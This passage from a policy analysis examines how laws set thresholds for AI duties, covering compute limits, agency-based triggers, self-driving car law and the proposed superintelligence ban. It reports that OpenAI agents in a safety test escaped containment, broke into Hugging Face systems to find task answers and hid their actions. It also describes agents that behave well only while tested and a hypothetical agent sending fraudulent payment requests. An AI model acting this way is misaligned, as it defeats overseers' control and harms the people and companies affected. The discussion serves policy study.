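California's law is simpler and harder to adjust. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties, but only large developers must publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. While the bill was in the legislature, its sponsors raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). State officials must reassess the definitions every year,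 but they can only recommend changes.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a minimum compute cost of $100 million and also covered distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois requires the same disclosures, but also requires outside audits to check that companies follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Apart from those audits, the three state laws mainly require openness, safety plans and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). These duties are fairly light for companies of this size, which makes a rough threshold easier to defend.

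Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. A discussion draft of June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used California's definition. The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, relies more on the developer's characteristics. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that a developer's duties vary with its size, and that coverage depends on how much it spends on AI research. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

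A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argues for moving from regulating models to regulating the largest developers as organisations, because some dangers, such as an insider sabotaging a safety system, aren't tied to any one model. A spending test also still works when developers change how they train models, but it misses a small company with a dangerous model.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for using compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute rises with a model's capabilities, and that capabilities rise with risk. Developers can easily calculate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold tends to exempt developers who couldn't afford to comply. But they recommend it only as a first filter for deciding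 which models deserve a closer look, not for determining which precautions a developer takes.

Pistillo and colleagues (2025) take much the same position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, where crossing a threshold would trigger notification and further evaluation. The legal research group LawAI also calls compute an excellent initial filter, to be combined with capability tests, tiers and exemptions. These sources are less independent than they seem, since Heim and LawAI's director are both co-authors of the Pistillo paper.

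A compute threshold is useful as a filter because full evaluations are expensive and nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a full evaluation costs $1 million per model. Evaluating them all would cost $1 billion. If the threshold selects 50 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones, evaluation costs $50 million but misses two dangerous models. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what harm those two can do and whether the number of dangerous models below the threshold stays at two.

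### What compute misses

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that a fixed compute threshold is likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released the year before. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much training compute.

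This is partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train could be matched 27 months later with 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold and right at the EU's. The estimate is rough. At the slowest halving time that Ho and colleagues considered plausible, 14 months, the same tenfold drop would take nearly four years.

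Distillation can let a developer train a capable model with less compute. For example, training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10²⁶ FLOP. Having that model write a trillion tokens of text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training a model of 20 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 6 × 10²³. Even if a regulator counts the writing as part of the small model's training, the total is only about a quarter of the EU threshold. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may inherit some of the abilities that worried the legislature. New York gave up a provision aimed at such models when it removed distilled models from its definition.

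Developers can also use more compute when a model runs instead of during training. In September 2024, a few months after Heim and Koessler's and Hooker's papers, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Letting such a model reason for longer improves its answers on hard problems but doesn't change its training compute.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with a modest amount of extra training, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. One of the best models in the world was therefore below both the EU and California thresholds. The Commission could still have designated it as a model with systemic risk, but California's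 definition has no provision for designating models below the threshold.

OpenAI then released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused more on later stages of training. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, and leading models do now use about 10²⁷ FLOP. So Hooker was right that a fixed number would lose its meaning quickly. But leading companies have kept using more compute, so a threshold still covers most of them, though it covers companies a year or two behind much less reliably.

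### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. The first to pass 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, which means the number would nearly double each year.

The Center objects that a line meant for a handful of systems will end up covering a couple of hundred. This is a good objection if lawmakers wanted to watch only the few most advanced models. But if they wanted to cover every model that could help someone cause mass casualties, the objection is weak, because a larger number of covered models would mean there were more dangerous models that needed oversight.

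These two purposes require opposite changes to the threshold. A legislature must raise it as training runs get bigger if the aim is to keep the regulated group small, but lower it as training gets more efficient if the aim is to keep covering the same dangerous abilities. If a statute uses only the term "frontier model", its reviewers can do either.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would serve the first purpose automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that a rule covering models close to that run in compute would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising. Hooker prefers a moving threshold. But a developer under such a rule can't be sure in advance whether its model is covered, because that depends on what its rivals have trained. As the threshold rose, the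 rule would also stop covering some models that were no less dangerous than before.

### The dispute over a federal line at 10²⁵

In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers that build models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, compared the scheme to aviation safety, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a release. The proposal set a lower, stricter compute threshold than Anthropic had accepted nine months earlier. When it endorsed SB 53, the company called 10²⁶ FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but said it might miss some powerful models.

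Politico published a leaked draft of Anthropic's bill on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that the line is about a hundred times below the leading models, and that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

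The 30-day run on 10,000 chips, which just passes 10²⁵, takes 7.2 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run at 10²⁷ would cost about $1.4 billion. If compliance costs $2 million either way, it adds about 14% to the cost of the smaller run and 0.14% to the cost of the larger one.

Anthropic's second condition, the company test, partly addresses this. Under it, a start-up with $40 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget could train a model well above 10²⁵ and still have no duties. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post on X in which Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the leaked draft as a translation of the June proposal into legislative language. If a final bill keeps the company test, it won't apply to most of Silicon Valley soon.

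But Sacks wrote "eventually", and as training gets cheaper, almost any serious AI company will pass 10²⁵, so the compute condition will no longer exclude anyone. Only the money tests would then limit which companies the law covers. More companies will pass those too as the industry grows, because Anthropic's proposal adjusts the $500 million only for inflation. To address this, the proposal would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year and consider a threshold based on capabilities later.

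The comparison with leading models is less persuasive. It shows that a 10²⁵ model is no longer at the frontier, but Anthropic's proposal is about the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. If a 10²⁵ model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it is no safer because another model is a hundred times larger. Efficiency gains also mean that a 10²⁵ model can do more each year. To show that the line is too low, Sacks would need evidence that models near it don't pose these risks. Dozens of such models exist, so the evidence should be easy to collect.

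Sacks also objects more broadly to testing before release. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes the warning that approval queues would handicap the United States against China. If that is right, it counts against the duty to test at any threshold, so raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would not answer the objection.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft from the other side. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid" because it would override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic said within days of the leak that it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP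 Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a related gap in OpenAI's June federal blueprint, which explained how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than how anyone would define the thresholds.

The EU's presumption would address part of Sacks's complaint. EU law compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the developer of a model at the 10²⁵ threshold has a better chance of rebutting the presumption each time the leading models improve. But this comparison would also exempt a model that was far behind the leaders and still dangerous. A federal bill could instead let developers rebut the presumption by using specific tests to show that their model lacks dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. The developer would pay for the testing only once.

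### Compared with blood alcohol and age

Training compute is a very practical proxy. A developer knows it before training starts, whereas a driver has to guess her blood alcohol level. Checking it takes little effort, though more than checking a date of birth. Even a 30% error is small compared with the tenfold gap between competing thresholds.

A compute threshold is easier to manipulate than an age or blood-alcohol limit. Nobody can change her age, and a driver who lowers her blood alcohol becomes safer. A developer who trains a smaller model on less text also gets a weaker model, which is what lawmakers would want. But a developer who distils a larger model, or moves computing from training to use, can stay under the threshold and keep much of the capability. Developers also choose their training compute in advance, so they can aim for 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, whereas the drivers in Hansen's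 study could not aim for a blood alcohol level of 0.079.

The main weakness of compute thresholds is their link to risk. Researchers have studied drunk driving by comparing thousands of drivers who crashed with thousands who didn't. AI models have caused too few catastrophes for a similar study, so the evidence is indirect. Compute is used to predict test scores, which are assumed to indicate danger. The link between compute and risk also changes over time. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a year of progress lets developers reach the same performance with about a third of the compute. By contrast, a blood alcohol level of 0.08% impairs a driver about as much today as it did in 1962, and 16-year-olds mature at roughly the same pace from one decade to the next.

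Still, compute is a much better proxy than THC in a driver's blood, which barely tracks impairment. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, at least among models of the same year. Compute is therefore good enough for deciding who must notify a regulator and submit to tests, provided that someone has the power to move the threshold and to cover dangerous models that fall below it. Cravath (2026) lists other ways to sort models, including benchmark scores, revenue, number of users and type of use. Benchmark scores are closer to what these laws are meant to regulate, but they are available only after training, and a developer that wants a low score may make little effort to raise it.

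Training compute is a poor basis for stricter rules, such as a licence requirement or a ban, where a wrong or outdated threshold does more harm. It also doesn't measure what people do with a model after training. Training compute is the same whether the model answers a single question or runs for a week with $100,000 to spend.

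## Whether the reasoning transfers to duties triggered by agency

A law about what people do with a model after training needs a criterion other than compute, and agency is an obvious candidate. The legal thresholds for age, alcohol and compute show roughly what standards an agency threshold would have to meet.

| Condition | Age | Blood alcohol | Training compute | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
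| Clear cases at both ends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable proxy | Date of birth | Breath or blood test | Training and chip records | Several, with no agreed way to combine them |
| Link to risk | Good on average, poor for individuals | Strong, from crash studies | Indirect, from test scores | Plausible, but depends on reliability and permissions |
| Resistance to manipulation | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
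| Stability | Decades | Decades | A year or two | Settings can change in minutes |

The clear cases cause no trouble, since the text predictor and the $100,000 trading agent still mark the two ends.

Agency is harder to measure than blood alcohol. An operator can record how long an agent runs, how much it can spend and how many actions it takes between human checks. Researchers have proposed scales that combine such quantities, but none is as well established as the breath test.

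The number of actions an agent takes between human checks only partly determines its risk. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake in each action, independent of its other actions. If a person checks its work every 100 actions, the chance of at least one mistake before the check is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the person checks every 1,000 actions, the chance rises to 63%. Less supervision therefore means more risk if nothing else changes. But a better model that makes a serious mistake in one action out of 10,000 could take 1,000 actions between checks and still have about a 9.5% chance of a mistake. A cutoff at 500 unchecked actions would cover this agent but not the one checked every 100 actions, although both are equally likely to make a serious mistake before a check. How bad the mistake is depends on what the agent can access, which the cutoff doesn't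 measure.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. When the Wall Street Journal tried that version in its own building, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Its agency was presumably about the same in both places, but the people around it were different. This is only an anecdote, and better evidence would come from studies more like the crash studies, comparing agents that caused harm with agents that did similar jobs at the same time and didn't. Such studies require operators to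 keep records, which is a reason to start with a light record-keeping duty before anyone can justify a heavy one.

Agency is also easy to disguise. If the law exempts agents whose actions a person approves, an operator can have an agent ask for approval 400 times in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each request if the person does nothing else, and most people would soon click "yes" without reading the requests.

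It is unclear whether an agency cutoff should rise or fall as agents improve, whereas a compute threshold meant to catch dangerous abilities has to move down over time. More reliable agents are less likely to cause an accident in an hour of unsupervised running, which is a reason to raise a cutoff on running time. But a criminal can also do more damage with an hour of a better agent's time, which is a reason to lower it.

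### One model, many systems

Agency differs from training compute in two further ways that affect whom the law should address. First, a deployer, the person or company that puts a system to use, can change the system's agency in minutes. Giving a chatbot a payment card, access to a company's files or memory that lasts between sessions may only require changing its settings. Second, agency is a property of the whole deployed system, including its tools and permissions, so a regulator can't determine how much agency a system has just by knowing which model it uses.

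Suppose a company deploying a model can choose among four running times, four budgets, four sets of tools and three rules about human approval. It can build 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192 different systems, some no more agentic than a search engine. The model's maker may not know which one the company is running. The company knows the settings but may not know how the model tends to fail. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen such information gaps between makers and deployers.

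A system's agency can change quickly, but the law already handles some conditions that do. A driver's blood alcohol can go from zero to over the limit in an evening, so the law forbids driving while over the limit and police test drivers at the roadside, without permanently classifying anyone as a drunk driver. Age and training compute are different, because an official can check them once. A duty based on agency would have to work like the alcohol limit and apply whenever a system runs with certain settings. It would be easier to enforce in that a computer can log its own settings at every moment, while there is no such record of what a driver drank, but harder in that the operator keeps the log.

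A legislature could instead classify a system by what it could easily become. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, does this for superintelligence by covering systems that have the forbidden capabilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. Such wording stops a company from escaping a ban by selling a product with its tools switched off. Applied to agency, though, it would cover nearly every capable language model, because a programmer can turn most of them into agents in an afternoon. The agency cutoff would then be a cutoff for models, which the drafters were trying to avoid.

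### Self-driving cars and who is watching the road

Lawmakers have already dealt with one machine whose independence comes in degrees. SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- At Level 0, the car can warn the driver or intervene briefly, but she does the driving.
- At Level 1, it helps with either steering or speed.
- At Level 2, it handles both, and the driver has to keep watching the road.
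- At Level 3, it does all the driving in certain conditions, but she must take over when it asks.
- At Level 4, it does all the driving in certain conditions and never needs her to take over in them.
- At Level 5, it can drive anywhere a human driver could.

SAE presents these levels as technical descriptions, and they don't determine who is to blame for a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead tests whether a vehicle's designers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and whether it can do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if equipment, not a person, controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately.

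A Level 2 car therefore fails however well it drives, because someone has to watch the road. A Level 4 car can pass. A Level 3 car can pass if the person behind the wheel only has to respond to a clear demand to take over, but it should fail if the design relies on her to notice trouble herself. Applying this test doesn't require anyone to judge how intelligent the car is or how much agency it has.

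Once the government has authorised a vehicle and the person in the driving seat has switched on its self-driving feature, she becomes a "user-in-charge" under the Act, and prosecutors can't charge her with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. She must still make sure the car is insured, and she can lose her protection by ignoring a demand to take over. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole Act in force by the second half of 2027.

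"Safely" is still a matter of degree under the Act, and ministers must publish safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. But a line about safety is much easier to defend, because researchers can count crashes.

A car company can also partly choose which side of the test its car falls on. If it tells drivers to supervise the car, the car stays at Level 2 and the drivers stay responsible, even if the car goes for hours without needing help and they have stopped paying attention. The Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether they need to supervise it, but it doesn't force a company to seek authorisation.

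The AI bill's drafters could borrow the central idea by asking whether the software's actions take effect without a person's decision, and whether anyone is watching who could stop it in time. The duty would then cover an agent that sends emails while its user is asleep, but not one that drafts emails for the user to send. It would also cover an agent that makes trades in milliseconds, even if someone were watching the screen, because nobody can step in that fast. These questions are easier to answer than how much agency the software has, although "in time" leaves some borderline cases.

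The comparison is limited because driving is one task, and everyone has a rough idea of what a careful and competent driver does. Nobody has a comparable standard for an agent that might both plan a wedding and rewrite a payroll system. The incentives also differ. In Britain, a carmaker applies for self-driving status because it helps sell cars. Under the AI bill, the same status would bring only duties, so operators would try to make it look as if a person were supervising the agent.

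### "Varying levels of autonomy" in European law

The EU AI Act's first definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The phrase sets no cutoff and covers both a spam filter and a trading agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems.

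Article 14 also uses a sliding scale, requiring human oversight of high-risk systems to match their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An annex lists a model's level of autonomy and access to tools among the factors the Commission can consider when deciding whether to designate the model as a systemic risk. This is a standard, since the Commission weighs those factors with others and no particular amount is decisive.

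Most of the Act's duties for AI systems depend on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for one of eight areas that include education and the administration of justice. A program that marks exams can therefore be high-risk even though it does one narrow job under supervision. Kolt's agent with $100,000 to spend on a retail platform probably isn't, because retail trade is not on the list. The sliding scale in Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover that agent.

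Gardhouse and colleagues trace the problem to three assumptions the Act's drafters made: that a system has clear boundaries when someone puts it into service, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each person involved has a definite role. These assumptions suit a program that screens job applications better than an agent that can pick up new tools, adapt during a task and depend on several companies at once. Gardhouse and colleagues also think that the oversight rules fit badly with systems marketed as needing no oversight.

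The EU imposes duties on makers of the most powerful models, and these duties also cover agents built on those models. But the duties fall on the maker, and a deployer that gives an ordinary model unusual permissions may have few duties of its own. The EU still has time to fix this because it has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### A ban on precursor traits

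American bills have gone further in tying legal duties to a system's abilities. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, defines artificial superintelligence partly by its capacity for long-term autonomous operation, according to CongressDocket, a website that tracks legislation. But the bill defines "advanced" systems as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a system's autonomy does not determine whether it counts as advanced.

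The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, bases its permanent ban directly on abilities. It would ban systems that outperform humans in most domains and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell those systems (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

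The widest provision concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

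- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

The capacities to deceive humans, help someone make a weapon and self-modify all come in degrees. A chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive humans, and one that explains school chemistry gives a little help to someone who wants to make a weapon. Self-modification depends on permissions as well as on the model. A deployer who lets an agent edit its own instructions gives it a way to modify its functions, and can remove that ability with one setting.

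Writing in Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen objected that existing models already qualify. In their press release, the sponsors had said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. Schlangen also pointed out that the criminal penalties, which go up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

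In the bill's defense, Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control of their systems, it is irresponsible to let them build stronger ones. His announcement cited an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during a safety test, over a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped their contained environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their task. They also tried to hide their actions and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Casar says that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher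 at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. On the vagueness of the definitions, Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the reply that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation.

Yampolskiy is right about that, and Schlangen's observation doesn't defeat the bill by itself. If the sponsors think that today's leading models are dangerous, a ban that covers them works as intended. The bill also punishes people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. This isn't a decisive objection either, because a drunk-driving limit applies to drivers who haven't hit anyone.

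The bill's problem is that it combines prison sentences with a loose standard that sets no minimum amount for traits every capable model has to some degree. An engineer can't easily find out whether she is complying. Alcohol limits, by contrast, rest on crash studies and set a number that drivers can stay well below. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the separate pause at 10²⁵ operations suggests that the sponsors didn't expect the traits to cover everything above that line. If so, they need to say how much of each trait is too much. They could, for example, ban a system that gives an amateur far more help with a biological weapon than a search engine does, which researchers can test by giving volunteers a harmless substitute task. They could also match the consequences to the danger. Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal that the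 campaign group published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy such systems and would ban only the most dangerous outright.

The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with AI systems that build better AI systems. That bill would have to define this process, which appears once in the September bill without a definition.

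### Other ways to trigger a duty

Some researchers want agency, or something close to it, to decide which systems the law restricts. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, argues that developers should be forbidden to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, because there is no safe way to find out whether such agents are safe. An agent of this kind might realise that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over, and if the testers gave it enough freedom to make the test realistic, the test itself could be dangerous. Even under this proposal, the regulator would estimate which resources, such as computing power, are enough to produce such an agent, and control those resources rather than measure agency directly.

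A more general argument for using agency as the trigger for duties is that lawmakers can't list every harmful thing an agent might do. An agent might have permission to read a calendar, send emails and pay invoices, which are all ordinary office tasks. If it can plan, it can also work out when the finance director is on a plane and send a colleague a fake request for payment. Lawmakers who considered each permission separately might see nothing to regulate.

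Others would ignore agency and regulate permissions, actions or settings. EU financial law has done something like this since 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides things like the timing, price or quantity of an order with limited or no human intervention. Firms that trade this way need risk controls and a way to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, whether or not the algorithm is an agent. "Limited" is vague, but its vagueness matters less than it would in a law about AI agents generally, because the rule covers only one kind of action and most cases are clear.

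EU data protection law takes a similar approach to decisions about people. It restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects if they are based "solely" on automated processing. Companies therefore have a reason to add a human who approves whatever the computer recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend. Courts can therefore disregard a human whose role is only nominal, but the Court settled that point more than five years after the law began to apply.

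Permissions are easier to measure than agency and more directly tied to the harm, but some are very broad. An agent with a web browser and its user's saved passwords can shop, publish, apply for loans and delete files, so a single item on its list of permissions may cover almost everything. A rule based on setting also has trouble with this agent, because its maker doesn't intend it for schools, courts or any other particular setting. Such triggers work best for actions that a statute can name, such as spending money, changing software that other people rely on, or contacting strangers.

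The remaining option is to have no threshold and let duties grow with the risk. Kolt proposes governing agents partly through visibility, so that people can see what agents do, and liability, so that someone pays for the harm they cause. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that because AI systems have no intentions, courts should judge them by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people who design and use them responsible. A court can award damages by deciding what went wrong and whether someone should have prevented it, without deciding whether the software was an agent. The damages would still usually increase with the software's agency, because the harm usually does.

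Liability avoids the sorites argument, but it applies only after harm has occurred. If an operator with $40,000 runs an agent that causes $10 million in losses, the victims will recover at most 0.4% of them unless the operator has insurance. For some harms, no one could pay enough to compensate the victims. Kolt also warns that ordinary monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. Liability therefore needs to be combined with duties that apply before harm occurs, and those duties need a threshold unless they are voluntary. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill described by Common Dreams, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents. The bill can leave the definition of "AI agent" vague because falling within it creates no legal obligation to follow the guidelines.

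For most of the duties in the drafters' bill, the better trigger looks like what an agent is permitted to do, combined with the British question of who is watching it. An agent that can spend other people's money with no one in a position to stop it is a good candidate for requirements to keep records and name a person in charge, whichever theory of agency is right. The case for using agency in the broader sense as the trigger is stronger where the worry is that an agent will pursue its goal by means nobody thought to list, but regulators are also least able to measure agency there.

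### Duties that the system bears or is owed

Everything so far concerns duties on people and companies. A statute could also use agency to decide when a system bears duties of its own, or when others owe duties to it. The same word might appear in all three kinds of law, but a mistake would do very different amounts of harm in each.

Suppose that *p* is the probability that a system really belongs under a rule, *c* is the cost of applying the rule when it doesn't belong, and *m* is the cost of failing to apply the rule when it does. It makes sense to apply the rule if *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that

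*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

For a record-keeping duty, *c* might be $1,000 and *m* might be $99,000, the cost of being unable to trace a serious failure. The duty is then worth imposing if there is more than a 1% chance that the system needs it.

A law could also make the agent liable for the harm it does, in place of the company that runs it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider something similar, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. If the law wrongly treats a system as responsible, victims may have a claim against software with no money, at a cost of, say, $950,000. If it wrongly treats the system as not responsible, a company pays for something that wasn't really its fault, at a cost of perhaps $50,000. On those figures, lawmakers should shift liability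 only if they are more than 95% certain that the system is responsible. Requiring the system to carry insurance would lower that threshold, but a person or company would have to pay the premiums. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves responsibility away from the driver but does not make the car responsible.

Duties owed to a system raise a different question, since they exist for its sake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, 2024) treats consciousness and "robust agency" as two possible reasons why an AI system might matter morally. Many philosophers would accept only consciousness, or the capacity to suffer. Either way, running time and spending limits are poor evidence of moral status, as an agent doesn't acquire a stronger claim to decent treatment when its budget doubles. Mistakes in either direction could be terrible, since wrongly excluding a system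 could mean mistreating thousands of copies of something that matters, while wrongly including one could give its operator a reason to hesitate before shutting down an agent that is emptying bank accounts. Nobody can reliably estimate *p*, *c* or *m*.

The ease of changing a system's agency also matters more for these duties. If a deployer switches off an agent's memory and payment card at five o'clock, a record-keeping duty can sensibly lapse until morning. It would be odd if whatever people owed the agent lapsed too, and odder still if the deployer could end the obligation at will. A cutoff of twenty-four hours or $1,000 may be good enough to decide who keeps a log, but courts should not use it to decide whether an agent can be sued or wronged. Drafters can prevent that by stating in the definition that it applies only to the duties of makers and deployers.

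## Drafting a duty that depends on agency: a worked example

Before the drafters invent a measure of agency, they should check whether somebody has already tested one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the candidates and found no standard definition of an AI agent and no standard set of ways to measure one. Some of the measures they list score skill rather than agency. The Tool Dexterity Index, for example, adds a point each time an agent makes the best use of a tool and subtracts a point for each misuse, so a fraudster's agent could get a perfect score.

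### What researchers have proposed and what they have tested

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure agency inside the language model that runs an agent. They propose three dimensions:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently the system keeps the same preferences from one task to the next
- independent operation, or how far it goes ahead without asking a person
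- goal persistence, or how doggedly it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Researchers would record those numbers while the model went through scenarios involving a trait such as persistence, then train a simple statistical test, called a linear probe, to read the trait from them. Shifting the numbers in a direction that a second probe identifies should then strengthen or weaken the trait, so Boddy and Joseph call the tool an "agency slider". In 2024 another team used this technique to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tried it on agency and accept that it needs testing.

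Boddy and Joseph suggest four uses for the readings: tests before deployment, stricter limits on agency in sensitive settings, insurance premiums that rise with agency, and a hard ceiling that no system may exceed. An insurer could start with rough readings and correct its prices as claims came in, but a ceiling blocks a product outright, so it needs much better evidence. A high reading is not always a bad sign. Boddy and Joseph would want an agent that helps run critical infrastructure to be persistent, and an agent that always refuses to pay an invoice without a receipt would presumably score high on rigidity.

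Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested their measure on a small scale in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. They read an agent's code, without running it, and score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its parts interact, how often it consults a person, and how well a person can observe it. Some of this is easy to find in the code. For example, in AutoGen, the software kit they studied, a single setting determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to stop, or never.

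Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, and rated seven of them as never consulting the user. Their agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on actions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least about what the agents could do, which the drafters most need to know. One reason is that developers can add their own tools, which complicates the inspection. The pilot tested only whether raters agree, not whether agents with higher scores cause more harm.

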